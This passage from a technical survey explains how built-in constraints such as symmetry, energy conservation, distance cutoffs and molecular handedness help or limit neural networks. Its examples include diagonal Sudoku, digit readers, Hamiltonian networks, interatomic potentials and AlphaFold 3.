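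To fix this, the designer has to add only eight edges to the graph's 56, because each diagonal contains six pairs of cells and two of those pairs already share a box. A 9×9 board would need 54 new edges. The top left cell is then connected to the bottom right cell, but the cell below the top left one is not, so swapping the top two rows no longer leaves the graph unchanged. Giving the network information about each cell's position would also let it represent the right function. Palm and colleagues' network had this information but didn't need it for ordinary Sudoku.

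### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

The row swap is one example of a mismatch between a network's symmetry and the task's. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways the two can relate. Let f be the true function, x an input that occurs in the data, and g a transformation the network is built to respect.

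- Equivariance is *correct* at x if the transformed input g·x also occurs and f(g·x) = g·f(x).
- It is *incorrect* if g·x occurs but f(g·x) differs from g·f(x).
- It is *extrinsic* if g·x never occurs.

Suppose a digit-reading network always gives the same label to a digit and to that digit turned upside down. This symmetry is correct for a 0, which looks the same either way, and incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9. For a 4 the symmetry is extrinsic, meaning that it produces an image outside the data, because people don't write 4s upside down.

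Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance can all arise in one task. Rotating a diagonal Sudoku by 180 degrees rotates its solution too, so the network's equivariance to half-turns is correct. Its equivariance to swapping the first two rows is incorrect for puzzle A. But if puzzle A also had a 3 and a 2 in the middle of row 3, the swap would put two 2s on a diagonal. The swapped puzzle would then have no solution and would not appear in any collection of valid puzzles, so the equivariance to this swap would be extrinsic.

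Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that an incorrect symmetry causes. An invariant network must give an input and all its transformed copies the same label. It does best by choosing the most probable label among them, and it misclassifies the inputs that have other labels. For example, if two inputs that the network must treat alike have different labels and occur with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, the error is at least 0.3. Adding up the minimum errors for all such groups of inputs gives the minimum error for the whole task.

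When the answer is a number, the network minimizes its mean squared error on each group by returning the average of the right answers, and the minimum is their variance. For equivariant outputs, the minimum depends on how much the answers still differ after the transformation on each one is undone, and it is zero if they agree. These limits apply even to a network that can represent every function with the built-in symmetry and has unlimited data.

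Wang and colleagues tested the theory by training two networks to read digits. One was an ordinary convolutional network, and the other was an invariant network, which gives the same answer when an image is reflected or rotated by a quarter-turn. The invariant network can't distinguish a 6 from a 9, so the theorem limits its accuracy on printed digits to 90%.

| Digits | Ordinary network | Invariant network | Theoretical limit for the invariant network |
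|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, all | 96.6% | 92.5% | 90% |
| Printed 6 | 94.9% | 63.1% | 50% |
| Printed 9 | 96.1% | 76.2% | 50% |
| Printed 8 | 93.7% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Handwritten, all | 98.2% | 96.2% | not calculated |
| Handwritten 2 | 98.6% | 91.8% | not calculated |

The invariant network slightly exceeded the limit, probably because in some fonts a 6 is not exactly an upside-down 9. On 8s, where the symmetry does no harm, it beat the ordinary network. On handwritten digits, it also lost accuracy on 2s and 5s, which can look alike after a reflection.

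In another test, a simulated robot had to either stack two objects or sort objects by pushing a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. Its network was built so that mirroring the scene mirrors the robot's action. This is correct for stacking but not for sorting, so the network can do no better than chance at sorting. If half the tasks are stacking, its overall success rate can be at most 75%. As the share of stacking tasks changed, the measured success rate closely followed this limit, while an ordinary network's success rate stayed about the same.

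Extrinsic equivariance doesn't force any errors, because no two inputs in the data contradict each other, but it can make the task harder. When Wang and colleagues shaded the left and right sides of the robot's workspace in different greys, mirrored scenes no longer occurred in the data. The equivariant network could tell left from right, but only by learning which shade belonged to which side. It succeeded in 71.5% of sorting tasks, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary network. Earlier work had found that extrinsic equivariance can also improve performance, and Wang and colleagues leave open when it helps or harms.

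In many cases, a transformed input does occur, but less often than the original. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) gives the example of photographs in which baseballs appear in any orientation but coffee mugs mostly have the handle at the side. A network that ignores orientation may discard useful information about the mugs.

### Ties that a symmetric network cannot break

Even a true symmetry can prevent a network from giving a right answer. If a transformation g leaves the input x unchanged, then an equivariant network f gives f(x) = f(g·x) = g·f(x), so g must leave the output unchanged too. The network therefore cannot produce an output less symmetric than its input, even when the right answer is less symmetric.

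*Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (Xie and Smidt, 2024) illustrates this failure with the energy curve x⁴ − 2x² + 1, which is lowest at x = 1 and x = −1. Reflection leaves the curve unchanged, so a reflection-equivariant network that is given the curve and has to find a lowest point must return an answer equal to its own negative. The only such answer is 0, which is the average of the two right answers and lies at the top of the hump between them.

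Physicists call this *spontaneous symmetry breaking*. The laws and the set of right answers are symmetric, but no single right answer is symmetric. A magnetic material that cools without an external field becomes magnetised in a random direction. In *explicit symmetry breaking*, something such as an electric field that the designer doesn't know about makes the laws themselves asymmetric. The built-in symmetry is then false, and an equivariant network can't learn the true function.

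Spontaneous symmetry breaking also occurs in puzzles. In graph colouring, two neighbouring nodes may be interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the graph unchanged. Pellizzoni and Weber (2026), in *SCONE*, show that a network that colours all the nodes at once must give such a pair identical scores, and so can give both the same colour. Their solver colours one node at a time, so the two are no longer interchangeable once one of them has a colour. *Rethinking Graph Neural Networks for the Graph Coloring Problem* (2022) had already stated that a common class of message-passing networks cannot be optimal at colouring.

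Integer programming has the same difficulty. A solver looks for whole numbers that minimise a given quantity while satisfying linear constraints. If a company needs only one of two identical warehouses, the right answer is to open one and close the other, but a message-passing network rates both the same. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *When GNNs meet symmetry in ILPs* that such a network always gives interchangeable variables identical predictions. They note that about 32% of the problems in MIPLIB, a widely used collection of real cases, have some symmetry.

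Ordinary Sudoku avoids this problem because each puzzle has only one solution. Any rearrangement of the board that respects the rules and leaves the clues unchanged must also leave that solution unchanged. But a missing rule can create a tie that the full rules would break. In puzzle A, rows 3 and 4 are both blank, and only the diagonals distinguish them. Without the diagonal edges, the network gives both rows the same probabilities, so it can't solve even puzzle A if it fills in every cell at once. Filling in one cell at a time would break the tie, but the graph has no information about which choice is right, so the network would succeed at most half the time.

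### When a false constraint still helps

A slightly false constraint may still be worth having when data are scarce. Suppose a model's error after n training examples is

error = floor + k/n.

The floor is the error that no amount of data can remove, such as the minimum from Wang and colleagues' theorem, and k measures how many examples the model needs to reduce the rest. For example, a constrained model might have a floor of 0.05 and a k of 10, while a flexible model might have a floor of 0 and a k of 1,000.

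| Training examples | Error of the constrained model | Error of the flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 5.2% | 20% |
| 19,800 | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 100,000 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0% | 0.1% |

The two errors are equal when 0.05 + 10/n = 1,000/n, which gives n = 990/0.05 = 19,800. The constrained model is better only when there are fewer examples than this. A smaller floor raises that number. If the constraint were false so rarely that the floor was 0.005, the flexible model would need 198,000 examples to match the constrained one. A designer who can never collect that many would do better to keep the constraint.

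This example shows why a comparison at one dataset size can mislead. At 5,000 training examples, the constrained model has about a quarter of the flexible model's error. A test at that size alone wouldn't show that the constrained model has almost stopped improving, but training both models on several amounts of data would. Real learning curves have other shapes; the errors of the interatomic potentials, for instance, fell more slowly than 1/n.

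### Missing, superfluous and false relations

Designers can make three mistakes with relations. If they leave out one that matters, such as the diagonal edges, the network may have an error floor. If they add one that doesn't matter, the network can often learn to ignore it, but it needs more examples to do so. If they build in a false one, such as a rule that two unrelated cells must hold different digits, the network will reject correct solutions.

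A network can learn to ignore an extra connection only if the rest of its architecture lets it tell that connection apart from the others. In a Sudoku network that applies the same message function along every edge, an edge between two unrelated cells has the same effect as a false rule.

Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, compared such mistakes in simulated traffic scenes. Each signal influences the pedestrians and cars it controls, and pedestrians influence the cars whose path they are in. The model uses one small network to predict whether a pedestrian crosses, another to predict whether a car brakes, and so on, and it reuses each network for all objects of that type. The designer supplies a graph that determines which inputs each network receives.

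The researchers trained the model on 10,000 observations of one scene. It then had to estimate how likely a car in a different scene would be to brake if someone made the two pedestrians in its path cross. They repeated this ten times with four graphs:

| Graph given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct | highest, along with the next graph |
| No influence of signals on pedestrians | about the same as with the correct graph |
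| Every signal and pedestrian connected to everything they could influence | lower |
| No influence of signals on cars | lowest |

A likely explanation is that the question already fixes what the pedestrians do, so what makes them cross no longer matters. The signal's influence on the car still matters because people tend to cross when the signal stops traffic, and a model without that influence will wrongly attribute the braking it causes to the pedestrians. Whether a missing relation leads to wrong answers can therefore depend on the question.

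Even with a wrong graph, these models did at least as well as models that split each scene into separate combinations of one signal, one pedestrian and one car, including when the split-scene models had the correct causal graph. So an imperfect description of the relations was at least as useful as one that ignored who was related to whom. However, this was one question in small simulated scenes, and Ejaz and Bareinboim stress that the results depend on the graph, the question and the type of mistake.

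They also tested mistakes in how the model combines several influences. In one simulation, braking depended on how many of the related signals and pedestrians were active. A model that received only the majority state was much less accurate, because the count can't be recovered from the majority. When braking depended on the majority instead, a model that received the count lost little accuracy, because it could work out the majority from the count.

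An older experiment on a medical example gave a similar result. In *Neural Bayesian Network Understudy*, Rabaey, De Boom and Demeester (2022) trained models on 100 samples of seven yes/no variables, such as smoking and lung cancer, and gave them a causal graph with one edge randomly removed or added. Removing an edge made the results vary more between runs, while adding one seemed to do no harm. The researchers argue that an extra edge only allows for a dependence, whereas a missing edge can rule out one that exists.

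Designers who are unsure about a relation may be able to tell the network so. In *Use What You Know*, Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained a general model to estimate the effects of interventions from a table of data. For any two variables, users can also tell the model that one causes the other, that it doesn't, or that they don't know. The researchers corrupted a growing share of the entries in correct descriptions, either changing them to "unknown" or reversing them. On 100,000 samples of synthetic data, accuracy fell gradually with "unknown" entries but quickly and substantially with reversed ones.

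Their two-variable example shows why. Suppose T has a small effect on Y, but the data are equally consistent with Y affecting T. Without information about the direction, the model gives each possibility half the weight. If the user states the wrong direction, the model predicts that changing T has no effect on Y. This prediction follows correctly from the false direction, and the data cannot correct it.

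Extra relations can still lower accuracy, even when a network is able to ignore them. In an earlier study of message-passing networks, *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2024) generated examples with random edges and labels that depended only on the sum of the nodes' features. The network reached 94.5% accuracy with the edges and 97.5% without them. Zero weights on the neighbours' features would have made the network ignore the edges, but training didn't produce those weights.

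Their analysis of a simple one-layer network explains the problem. Once the network has added up the results for all nodes, its output is

w₁·Σᵢ xᵢ + w₂·Σᵢ dᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the feature list of node i, dᵢ is its number of neighbours, and w₁ and w₂ are learned weights. The right solution uses only the first sum. But the second sum is usually similar to the first, and gradient descent favours solutions with small weights, which it can achieve by using both. The result can fit the training graphs and fail on others, such as graphs with isolated nodes, for which dᵢ is zero. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that for some pairs of graph distributions, a network trained on unlimited data from one has an error of at least 25% on the other.

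The problem disappears in this model if every node has the same number of neighbours, because the second sum is then a multiple of the first. This is true of the ordinary Sudoku graph, where each cell has 20 peers, but in most graphs the number of neighbours varies.

Unnecessary connections also increase the need for data. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared a network that joined each particle or atom to its eight nearest neighbours with one that joined every pair. The fully connected network was less restricted in which interactions it learned, but its results depended heavily on having enough good data. Its error was higher on two of the physical tasks, at 1.250 against 0.892 and 0.736 against 0.713. The two networks also differed in other respects, so the connections may not account for the whole difference.

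### Why the failure can go unnoticed

The network's wrong answer to puzzle B satisfies all 56 built-in restrictions. A program that checks rows, columns and boxes would accept it, and so would a person who didn't know about the diagonals. The designers would notice a crash or a grid with two 7s in the same row, but they might miss this error because the grid is a valid solution to a slightly different puzzle.

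Easy test puzzles can hide the gap as well. Puzzle A has six solutions under the ordinary rules, but only one also satisfies the diagonal rule. Adding a 3 and a 2 in the middle of row 3 leaves only that solution, so a network that cannot represent the diagonal rule can still find it. If every test puzzle has enough clues to leave one solution under the ordinary rules, the network could get a perfect score on the diagonal variant without being able to represent its extra rule.

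Designers are more likely to miss an omitted rule when they generate the test data themselves. Someone who forgot the diagonals when drawing a puzzle's graph will probably forget them when writing the puzzle generator, and a physics simulator written without friction produces test cases without friction. Such tests measure how well the network learned the designers' assumptions but can't show whether those assumptions are true.

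Real data are similarly limited if they lack the situations in which the rule matters. Ejaz and Bareinboim describe two possible rules for a car at a pedestrian crossing. Under one, the car tends to brake if at least one of its signals tells pedestrians to walk; under the other, it does so if an odd number do. If every car in the data has at most one signal, the two rules predict the same behaviour. But if a car has two signals that both tell pedestrians to walk, and nobody is crossing, the first rule gives an 80% chance of braking and the second gives 20%. No number of single-signal scenes can determine which rule is right, so a model that has learned the wrong one passes every test drawn from them.

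Overall accuracy can also hide a failure that affects only some inputs. The invariant digit reader's overall accuracy drops only modestly, to 92.5%, but its accuracy on 6s is 63%. Designers can look for such inputs by applying each built-in symmetry to solved examples and checking whether the results are still correct. Swapping two rows of a solved diagonal grid would reveal the missing rule, provided the person or program checking the result knows all the rules.

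## What physical models left out: friction, distant forces and molecular handedness

Models of physical systems can also fail on effects their designers left out. A network designed to conserve energy cannot represent friction, and a potential that includes only nearby atoms omits forces from distant charges. Conversely, when AlphaFold's designers removed built-in constraints so that the protein model could handle other molecules, some of its predictions broke rules that those constraints had enforced.

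### Energy conservation and friction

Without friction, a swinging pendulum keeps its total energy. An ordinary network trained to predict its motion learns this only approximately. The errors add up over thousands of small predicted steps, so the simulated pendulum gradually gains or loses energy.

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, built energy conservation in. Their network takes a position q and a momentum p (mass times velocity) and returns a single number, H(q, p), which plays the role of the energy. The program then differentiates H and gets the motion from the equations that William Hamilton introduced in the 19th century:

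dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Training adjusts the weights that determine H to bring these two rates closer to the observed ones. For a mass of 1 on a spring of stiffness 1, the correct function is H = (q² + p²)/2. The equations then give dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q, so the mass's velocity equals its momentum and the spring pulls it back toward its rest position.

Along any path the network predicts, H changes at the rate

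dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0,

whatever the weights are. Greydanus and colleagues trained this network and an ordinary one on 25 noisy recordings of a simulated frictionless spring. The two were equally good at predicting the rates of change at single points, with test losses of 0.036 and 0.037. In long simulations, however, the ordinary network's mean squared error in energy was 0.170 and the Hamiltonian network's was 0.00038. For two bodies orbiting each other, the Hamiltonian network's test loss was also about ten times lower. On an ideal pendulum the gain was smaller, with energy errors of 0.025 and 0.042.

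The same identity rules out friction. A spring with friction comes to rest at the same point wherever it starts. If H stayed constant along every path, its value at each starting point would equal its value at the resting point, so H would be the same everywhere. Its derivatives would then be zero, and nothing would move. *PHAST* (2026), which proposes a model for systems that lose energy, describes the limit in terms of volume. Hamiltonian motion preserves the volume that a set of states fills in the space of positions and momenta, whereas friction shrinks it.

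Greydanus and colleagues saw the effect in data from a real pendulum with slight friction. The Hamiltonian network had a higher loss than the ordinary network on both the test data (0.0060 against 0.0022) and the training data (0.0092 against 0.0027), as expected if it cannot represent the right function. Its energy error over a long simulation was still far lower, at 0.014 against 0.390, because the friction was so slight that ignoring it caused less error than the ordinary network accumulated. The evidence is thin, since all the data came from one recording, split into the first four fifths for training and the rest for testing.

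The usual repair is to give friction a term of its own. In a *port-Hamiltonian* network, the second equation becomes

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q − D·∂H/∂p + F,

where D is a damping strength that cannot be negative and F is an outside force. Since ∂H/∂p is the velocity, the new term is a drag that grows with speed. Without an outside force, dH/dt equals −D(∂H/∂p)², so the system can lose energy but never create it. The network in *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) learns the energy, the damping and the force as three separate functions.

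The survey *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) reports that researchers have validated a model of this type, with a term for friction and air drag, on pendulums, ground vehicles and quadrotors. *Stochastic Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2026) reports that such a network was about ten times as accurate as an ordinary one in long predictions of noisy oscillators. But the designers had to supply more knowledge. In those experiments, they fixed the equations for how energy moves between the parts of the system, and the network learned mainly the energy function. *PHAST* notes that earlier work on port-Hamiltonian learning also mostly assumed a known structure.

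Another option is to keep Hamilton's equations and let the energy function change with time. A spring with friction moves exactly like a frictionless one whose mass and stiffness both grow exponentially at the same rate. The argument against friction no longer applies, because H is not constant along a path. *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System* (Rayamajhi and Singal, 2026) found that networks can predict a damped oscillator described this way, although they varied in how well they recovered the underlying energy function.

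### Which part of the constraint helped

All these repairs are based on the assumption that energy conservation was the useful part of the design. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* by separating the design's ingredients. They compared Hamiltonian networks with a baseline *neural ODE*, a network that outputs the rates of change directly. They trained both on frictionless pendulum systems, then had them predict motions 20 times as long as those in training.

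The Hamiltonian networks predicted the motion better, but energy conservation did not explain why. They conserved the true energy no better than neural ODEs with equally accurate predictions. A Hamiltonian network keeps its learned energy function, H, constant, but training fits only the slopes of H. Small errors in the slopes can add up to a large difference between H and the true energy.

Gruver and colleagues then imposed the rest of the Hamiltonian structure on the neural ODE as a soft constraint, adding a penalty to the loss whenever the predicted motion violated that structure. Even at the best penalty strength, the benefit was negligible.

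Most of the advantage came from something simpler, which they call second-order structure:

dq/dt = v

dv/dt = A(q, v)

Position changes at the rate given by the velocity v, so the network only has to learn the acceleration A. Hamiltonian networks that split the energy into a kinetic and a potential part have this structure too. Once the researchers built it in, the neural ODE matched the Hamiltonian network on pendulums made of springs, described by x and y coordinates. The Hamiltonian network still did better on chains of rigid pendulums described by angles, where the formula for the energy is much simpler than the formulas for the accelerations.

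Velocity still determines how position changes when there is friction, but energy is no longer conserved. On pendulums with drag, the second-order network matched a Hamiltonian network with added force terms while using a fraction of the parameters and computation. A Hamiltonian network without those terms fitted the data poorly.

The difference was also clear in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers use for walking and hopping robots. The networks trained on 40,000 very short stretches of motion and had to predict 200 steps ahead. Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot, and the second-order network did much better than either. But on two other systems, a rotor and a pendulum with magnets, the plain neural ODE did slightly better than the second-order network.

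Energy conservation is a safer assumption for atoms, but enforcing it slows the model down. Most interatomic potentials predict an energy and differentiate it to get the forces. Bigi and colleagues report that predicting the forces directly is two to three times faster, but a simulation may then gain or lose energy that it shouldn't. One compromise is to use the direct forces for most steps and the energy-conserving ones for the rest.

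### Distance cutoffs and electric charges

Interatomic potentials usually have a second built-in constraint, *locality*. The model adds up one energy contribution per atom, each of which depends only on neighbours within a fixed *cutoff* distance, often around 5 Å. In graph terms, edges join only atoms closer than the cutoff.

The justification is that two distant atoms usually affect the energy independently, so removing one changes the energy by the same amount whether or not the other is there. *A universal augmentation framework for long-range electrostatics in machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) explains that this makes learning and prediction efficient, because the model can treat the total energy as a sum of contributions from small neighborhoods. Bigi and colleagues put the typical number of edges at 30 to 50 per atom, so a system of 10,000 atoms has at most about 500,000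 edges. Connecting every atom to every other would take nearly 100 million.

Electric charges violate the assumption because the energy between two charges is proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between them, so it only halves when the distance doubles. Two ions with charges of +1 and −1 in empty space have an energy of −1.44 electronvolts at a distance of 10 Å and −0.72 electronvolts at 20 Å. A model with a 5 Å cutoff receives the same input in both cases, two atoms without neighbours, so it has to predict the same energy for both. It is therefore wrong by at least 0.36 electronvolts on one of them. It also predicts no force between the ions, however much data it trains on.

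Message passing extends the range by relaying signals from neighbour to neighbour. But according to *Electrostatic Phenomenology Benchmarks for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials in Electrochemistry* (2026), common designs reach only a few times the cutoff, which is not enough for electrostatic forces. Message passing doesn't help at all across empty space, because no atoms lie in between to relay the signal.

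*Long-Range Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Defect Energetics in SrTiO3* (2026) compared models on four tests with artificial point charges. The tests included distances between charges that did not occur in training, larger simulation cells and cells stretched in one direction. MACE, a message-passing potential with a cutoff, could not reproduce the forces beyond its range at all. MACE-LES, which adds an explicit long-range term to MACE, did well on all four.

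With the added term, *Latent Ewald Summation*, the model first assigns each atom a hidden charge. A fixed physical formula then computes the energy between all these charges, including those in the repeated copies of a crystal cell, and adds it to the short-range energy. The training data doesn't need to include the right charges, because the model infers them from the energies and forces. In the point-charge tests, predictions could be accurate even when the hidden charges didn't match the physical ones.

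A long-range connection alone was not enough. LOREM, which passes learned messages over long distances, was only partly successful in larger cells. MACE-POLAR, another model with an explicit long-range part, did well on the simpler tests but worse on stretched cells and on a displaced chain of charges. The electrochemistry benchmark paper points out that models that learn distant interactions entirely from data have no built-in preference for the correct 1/r law. Here, the best way to fix an overly narrow constraint was to add a more accurate one.

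That repair takes more computation, since every charge interacts with every other, and it adds assumptions. For example, a model that calculates each hidden charge only from the atom's immediate surroundings still cannot represent a charge that moves because of something far away. The benchmark paper lists such charge transfer among the recurring difficulties in electrochemistry. It proposes four tests of specific electrostatic effects, because a potential with low average errors in energy and force can still get these effects wrong.

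### How AlphaFold lost its built-in geometry

Proteins are folded chains of amino acids. Most amino acids have two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things build their proteins almost entirely from one of them, the L form. Chemists call this handedness *chirality*. Chirality is easy to get wrong because the distances between atoms are the same in both forms, but a drug of the wrong handedness may not fit its target.

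AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model from 2021, had much of the right geometry built in. It gave each amino acid a position and an orientation, and described its side chain by *torsion angles*, which measure how far parts of the chain are turned around their bonds. Turning a group of atoms around a bond doesn't change bond lengths or handedness. Penalties during training discouraged other errors, and a conventional physics calculation could correct those that remained in the finished structure.

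*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing most of the complexity of this part of AlphaFold 2 reduced accuracy only modestly. Its main benefit was therefore probably valid local chemistry rather than better overall shapes. It also tied the model to proteins, since drug molecules, DNA and metal ions aren't made of amino acids, and extending the scheme to arbitrary molecules would have made it much more complicated.

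AlphaFold 3 instead works directly on the coordinates of all the atoms. It is a *diffusion model*, a network trained to recover known structures after random noise has been added to them. It learns local details such as bond lengths from structures with a little noise, and the overall arrangement from structures with a lot. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. The developers also dropped equivariance and instead randomly rotated and shifted the structures during training.

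The new design covers nearly all the types of molecules in the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of such structures. In a standard test of placing a small molecule on a protein without being given the binding site, AlphaFold 3 came within 2 Å of the true position in about 81% of cases, compared with 38% for DiffDock, the best earlier method.

But nothing in the architecture now guarantees valid chemistry. On PoseBusters, a set of 428 proteins with bound small molecules, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions had the wrong handedness. The network had received reference structures with the right handedness, and the developers had chosen the best of 25 predictions for each case, with a heavy penalty for handedness errors. Some predictions also contained overlapping atoms, and in extreme cases whole chains lay on top of each other. Penalising overlaps in the ranking made them rarer, and nearly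 all those that remained were in large complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA.

The 4.4% is an average for one test set, and *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods* points out that the developers did not break it down by type of molecule. Errors are far more common for unusual building blocks. *HighRes_Builder* studied amino acids outside the standard set and found that AlphaFold 3 got the handedness right only about 64% of the time. It consistently turned mirror-image D amino acids into the L form, even when the input specified the D form. *Mirror-Peptidizer* cites an average error rate of 51% for short chains of D amino acids, which is no better than guessing. The network seems to have learned which form is common in its training data more than how to follow the input.

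### Putting the rules back

The models failed on friction and distant charges because their constraints excluded the correct function, so the designers had to loosen those constraints. AlphaFold 3, by contrast, can represent correct handedness and usually produces it. Drawing more predictions and discarding the bad ones therefore helps, whereas more attempts would not let a Hamiltonian network model friction. The rules AlphaFold 3 breaks hold for every molecule. AlphaFold 2 enforced some of them through a way of describing structures that suited only proteins, and the designers lost that enforcement when they dropped the description.

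Successors have restored such rules at the prediction stage. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, which presents an open model similar to AlphaFold 3, changes the probability of each structure x from p(x) to one proportional to

p(x)·e^(−λE(x)),

where E is large for structures with overlaps, distorted bonds or wrong handedness, and λ sets how much this counts. The program generates several candidates at once and favours those with a low E. This is a soft constraint, since an invalid structure becomes unlikely but not impossible.

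Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models*, correct atom positions directly. During roughly the last 40 of 200 noise-removal steps, their program pushes apart the most heavily overlapping atoms from different chains and repairs the bond lengths, angles, flat rings and handedness of small molecules. No atom moves more than 0.45 Å in a single correction.

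They tested this on Boltz-2 and OpenFold-3, two recent models of the same type. The *Boltz-2* paper reports better physical plausibility than Boltz-1, but many of Boltz-2's structures were still invalid. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of five predictions was physically valid. For comparison, that share was 74% for AlphaFold 3 on CASP15, a set of cases from a 2022 prediction contest.

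| Test set | Boltz-2 | OpenFold-3 | Either model with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP15 | 69.7% | 81.8% | 100% |
| CASP16 | 53.8% | 69.2% | 100% |
| PoseBusters, single proteins | 94.8% | 85.8% | 100% |
| PoseBusters, complexes | 50.0% | 58.5% | 100% |
| Boltz test set | 60.8% | 67.8% | 100% |

The accuracy of the structures hardly changed, and running times stayed within 3.5% of the original. Steering Boltz-2 with an energy function, as in Boltz-1, also produced valid structures in every case it completed, but it took 1.5 to 2.1 times as long and ran out of memory on nine large complexes.

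The timing of the corrections mattered a great deal. When Boltz-2 had produced invalid structures, correcting the finished structure once made only 22% of them valid. Repeating the correction until the violations were mostly gone raised this to 90% but made the structures less accurate. If corrections are made during the noise-removal steps, the network can adapt the rest of the structure to each one. The network undid about 92% of each correction in its next prediction, but the remainder accumulated. By the end, the overlaps in the network's own predictions had fallen by 80%, whereas without corrections they rose by 12%.

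The perfect scores cover only the rules that the program enforces. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues note that they don't check the strain from twisted bonds, the geometry of the protein backbone or the positions of hydrogen atoms. They also note that their method produces valid results in practice but doesn't guarantee them.

### Tests with altered binding sites

A structure can satisfy all these rules and still be physically wrong. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics...*, changed proteins so that a small molecule should no longer bind where it used to. One example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. In separate tests, they replaced the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP with glycine, which has almost no side chain; with bulky phenylalanine, which fills the pocket; and with amino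 acids of very different size and polarity.

AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all kept the ATP in the same position after the change to glycine. This may not be a mistake, because in a conventional physics simulation the ATP was bound 42% of the time in this version, compared with 61% in the original. With the other two changes, the ATP was never bound in the simulation, but all four models still tended to place it in the old pocket, in several cases with atoms overlapping.

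Masters and colleagues then made the same changes to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. For the unaltered proteins, 78% of its high-confidence predictions had the small molecule within 2 Å of its true position. After the changes, between 42% and 52% still had it within 2 Å of that original position. The researchers suggest that this is because the models rely heavily on related proteins, and a search for relatives is likely to return the same ones after a few amino acids have changed.

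The successors have not clearly overcome this weakness. Boltz-2's predictions of which compounds bind hardly change after mutations at key points of the binding site. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) finds a related problem in predicted protein structures, where the changes near a mutation resemble the ordinary variation between repeated measurements of one protein and seem to miss the deformation that the mutation causes.

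The validity corrections are unlikely to help, because they remove overlaps and repair bonds but contain no rule about which pocket attracts a molecule. They left the positions of small molecules almost unchanged in all five test sets. Steering can even hide the problem, as in one case Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues describe, where it moved all five of Boltz-2's predictions to the same physically valid but wrong binding position.

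## Constraints that data can override or supply

Atoms should not overlap in any molecule, so a program can always push overlapping atoms apart. Designers are often less certain about a rule. They may think that a symmetry holds only roughly, or know that a puzzle restricts pairs of cells but not which pairs. Users of Reuter and colleagues' causal model could mark uncertain relations "unknown", but most architectures lack this option. Designers can instead build in a preference that data can override, encode the preference in the network's starting weights, or fix only the form of the rules and let training supply their content.

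### Adding a free path to a constrained one

Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, give each layer of a network two paths and add their outputs:

layer(x) = A(x) + B(x)

Path A is equivariant whatever its weights are, and path B is an ordinary layer without restrictions. Training minimises

prediction error + ‖A‖²/(2σ²) + ‖B‖²/(2τ²),

where ‖A‖² and ‖B‖² are the sums of the squared weights in each path. The smaller σ or τ is, the more its path has to pay for large weights. In the physics experiments, σ² was 100,000 and τ² was 1, so a weight in the free path cost 100,000 times as much as an equal weight in the equivariant path.

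In the layer for nine digits, for example, path A would have the two shared weights and path B all 81 separate ones. If a task needed a stronger link from 3 to 7 than from 3 to 8, only path B could provide it, and training would use path B for this only if the gain in accuracy exceeded the penalty. Symmetric weights incur a smaller penalty even when σ and τ are equal, because the two paths can share them, and the squares of two half-sized weights add up to half the square of one whole weight. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried a symmetry penalty that failed to match equivariant architectures, but their network had to learn the symmetric functions, whereas path A can represent only those.

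Finzi and colleagues tested the method on two physics problems. In the first, a network predicts how hard it is to spin a set of five point masses about different axes, and the answer rotates with the masses. In the second, it predicts the motion of a double pendulum on springs, which behaves the same in every compass direction. The researchers then made both symmetries approximate by adding a term that singles out the vertical axis to the first problem and a light wind to the second. In a third version, they built in false symmetries. For the pendulum, these were all rotations in space, including those that turn it on its side, although gravity pulls only downwards.

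In tests repeated ten times each, the two-path network did nearly as well as a strictly equivariant one when the symmetry was exact. When the symmetry was approximate, it did better than both the strict network and an ordinary one. When the symmetry was false, it matched the ordinary network, while the strict network couldn't make accurate predictions.

The method also works for other built-in constraints, including the local, shared filters of a convolutional network. The table compares the errors of three networks on photographs and on four datasets of tabular measurements. The researchers rearranged these measurements into small "images", even though neighbouring entries have no special relation.

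| Data | Fully connected | Both paths | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (% misclassified) | 37.6 | 12.6 | 12.0 |
| Energy (squared error) | 0.39 | 0.73 | 1.34 |
| Fertility (squared error) | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.076 |
| Pendulum (squared error) | 4.65 | 4.25 | 4.63 |
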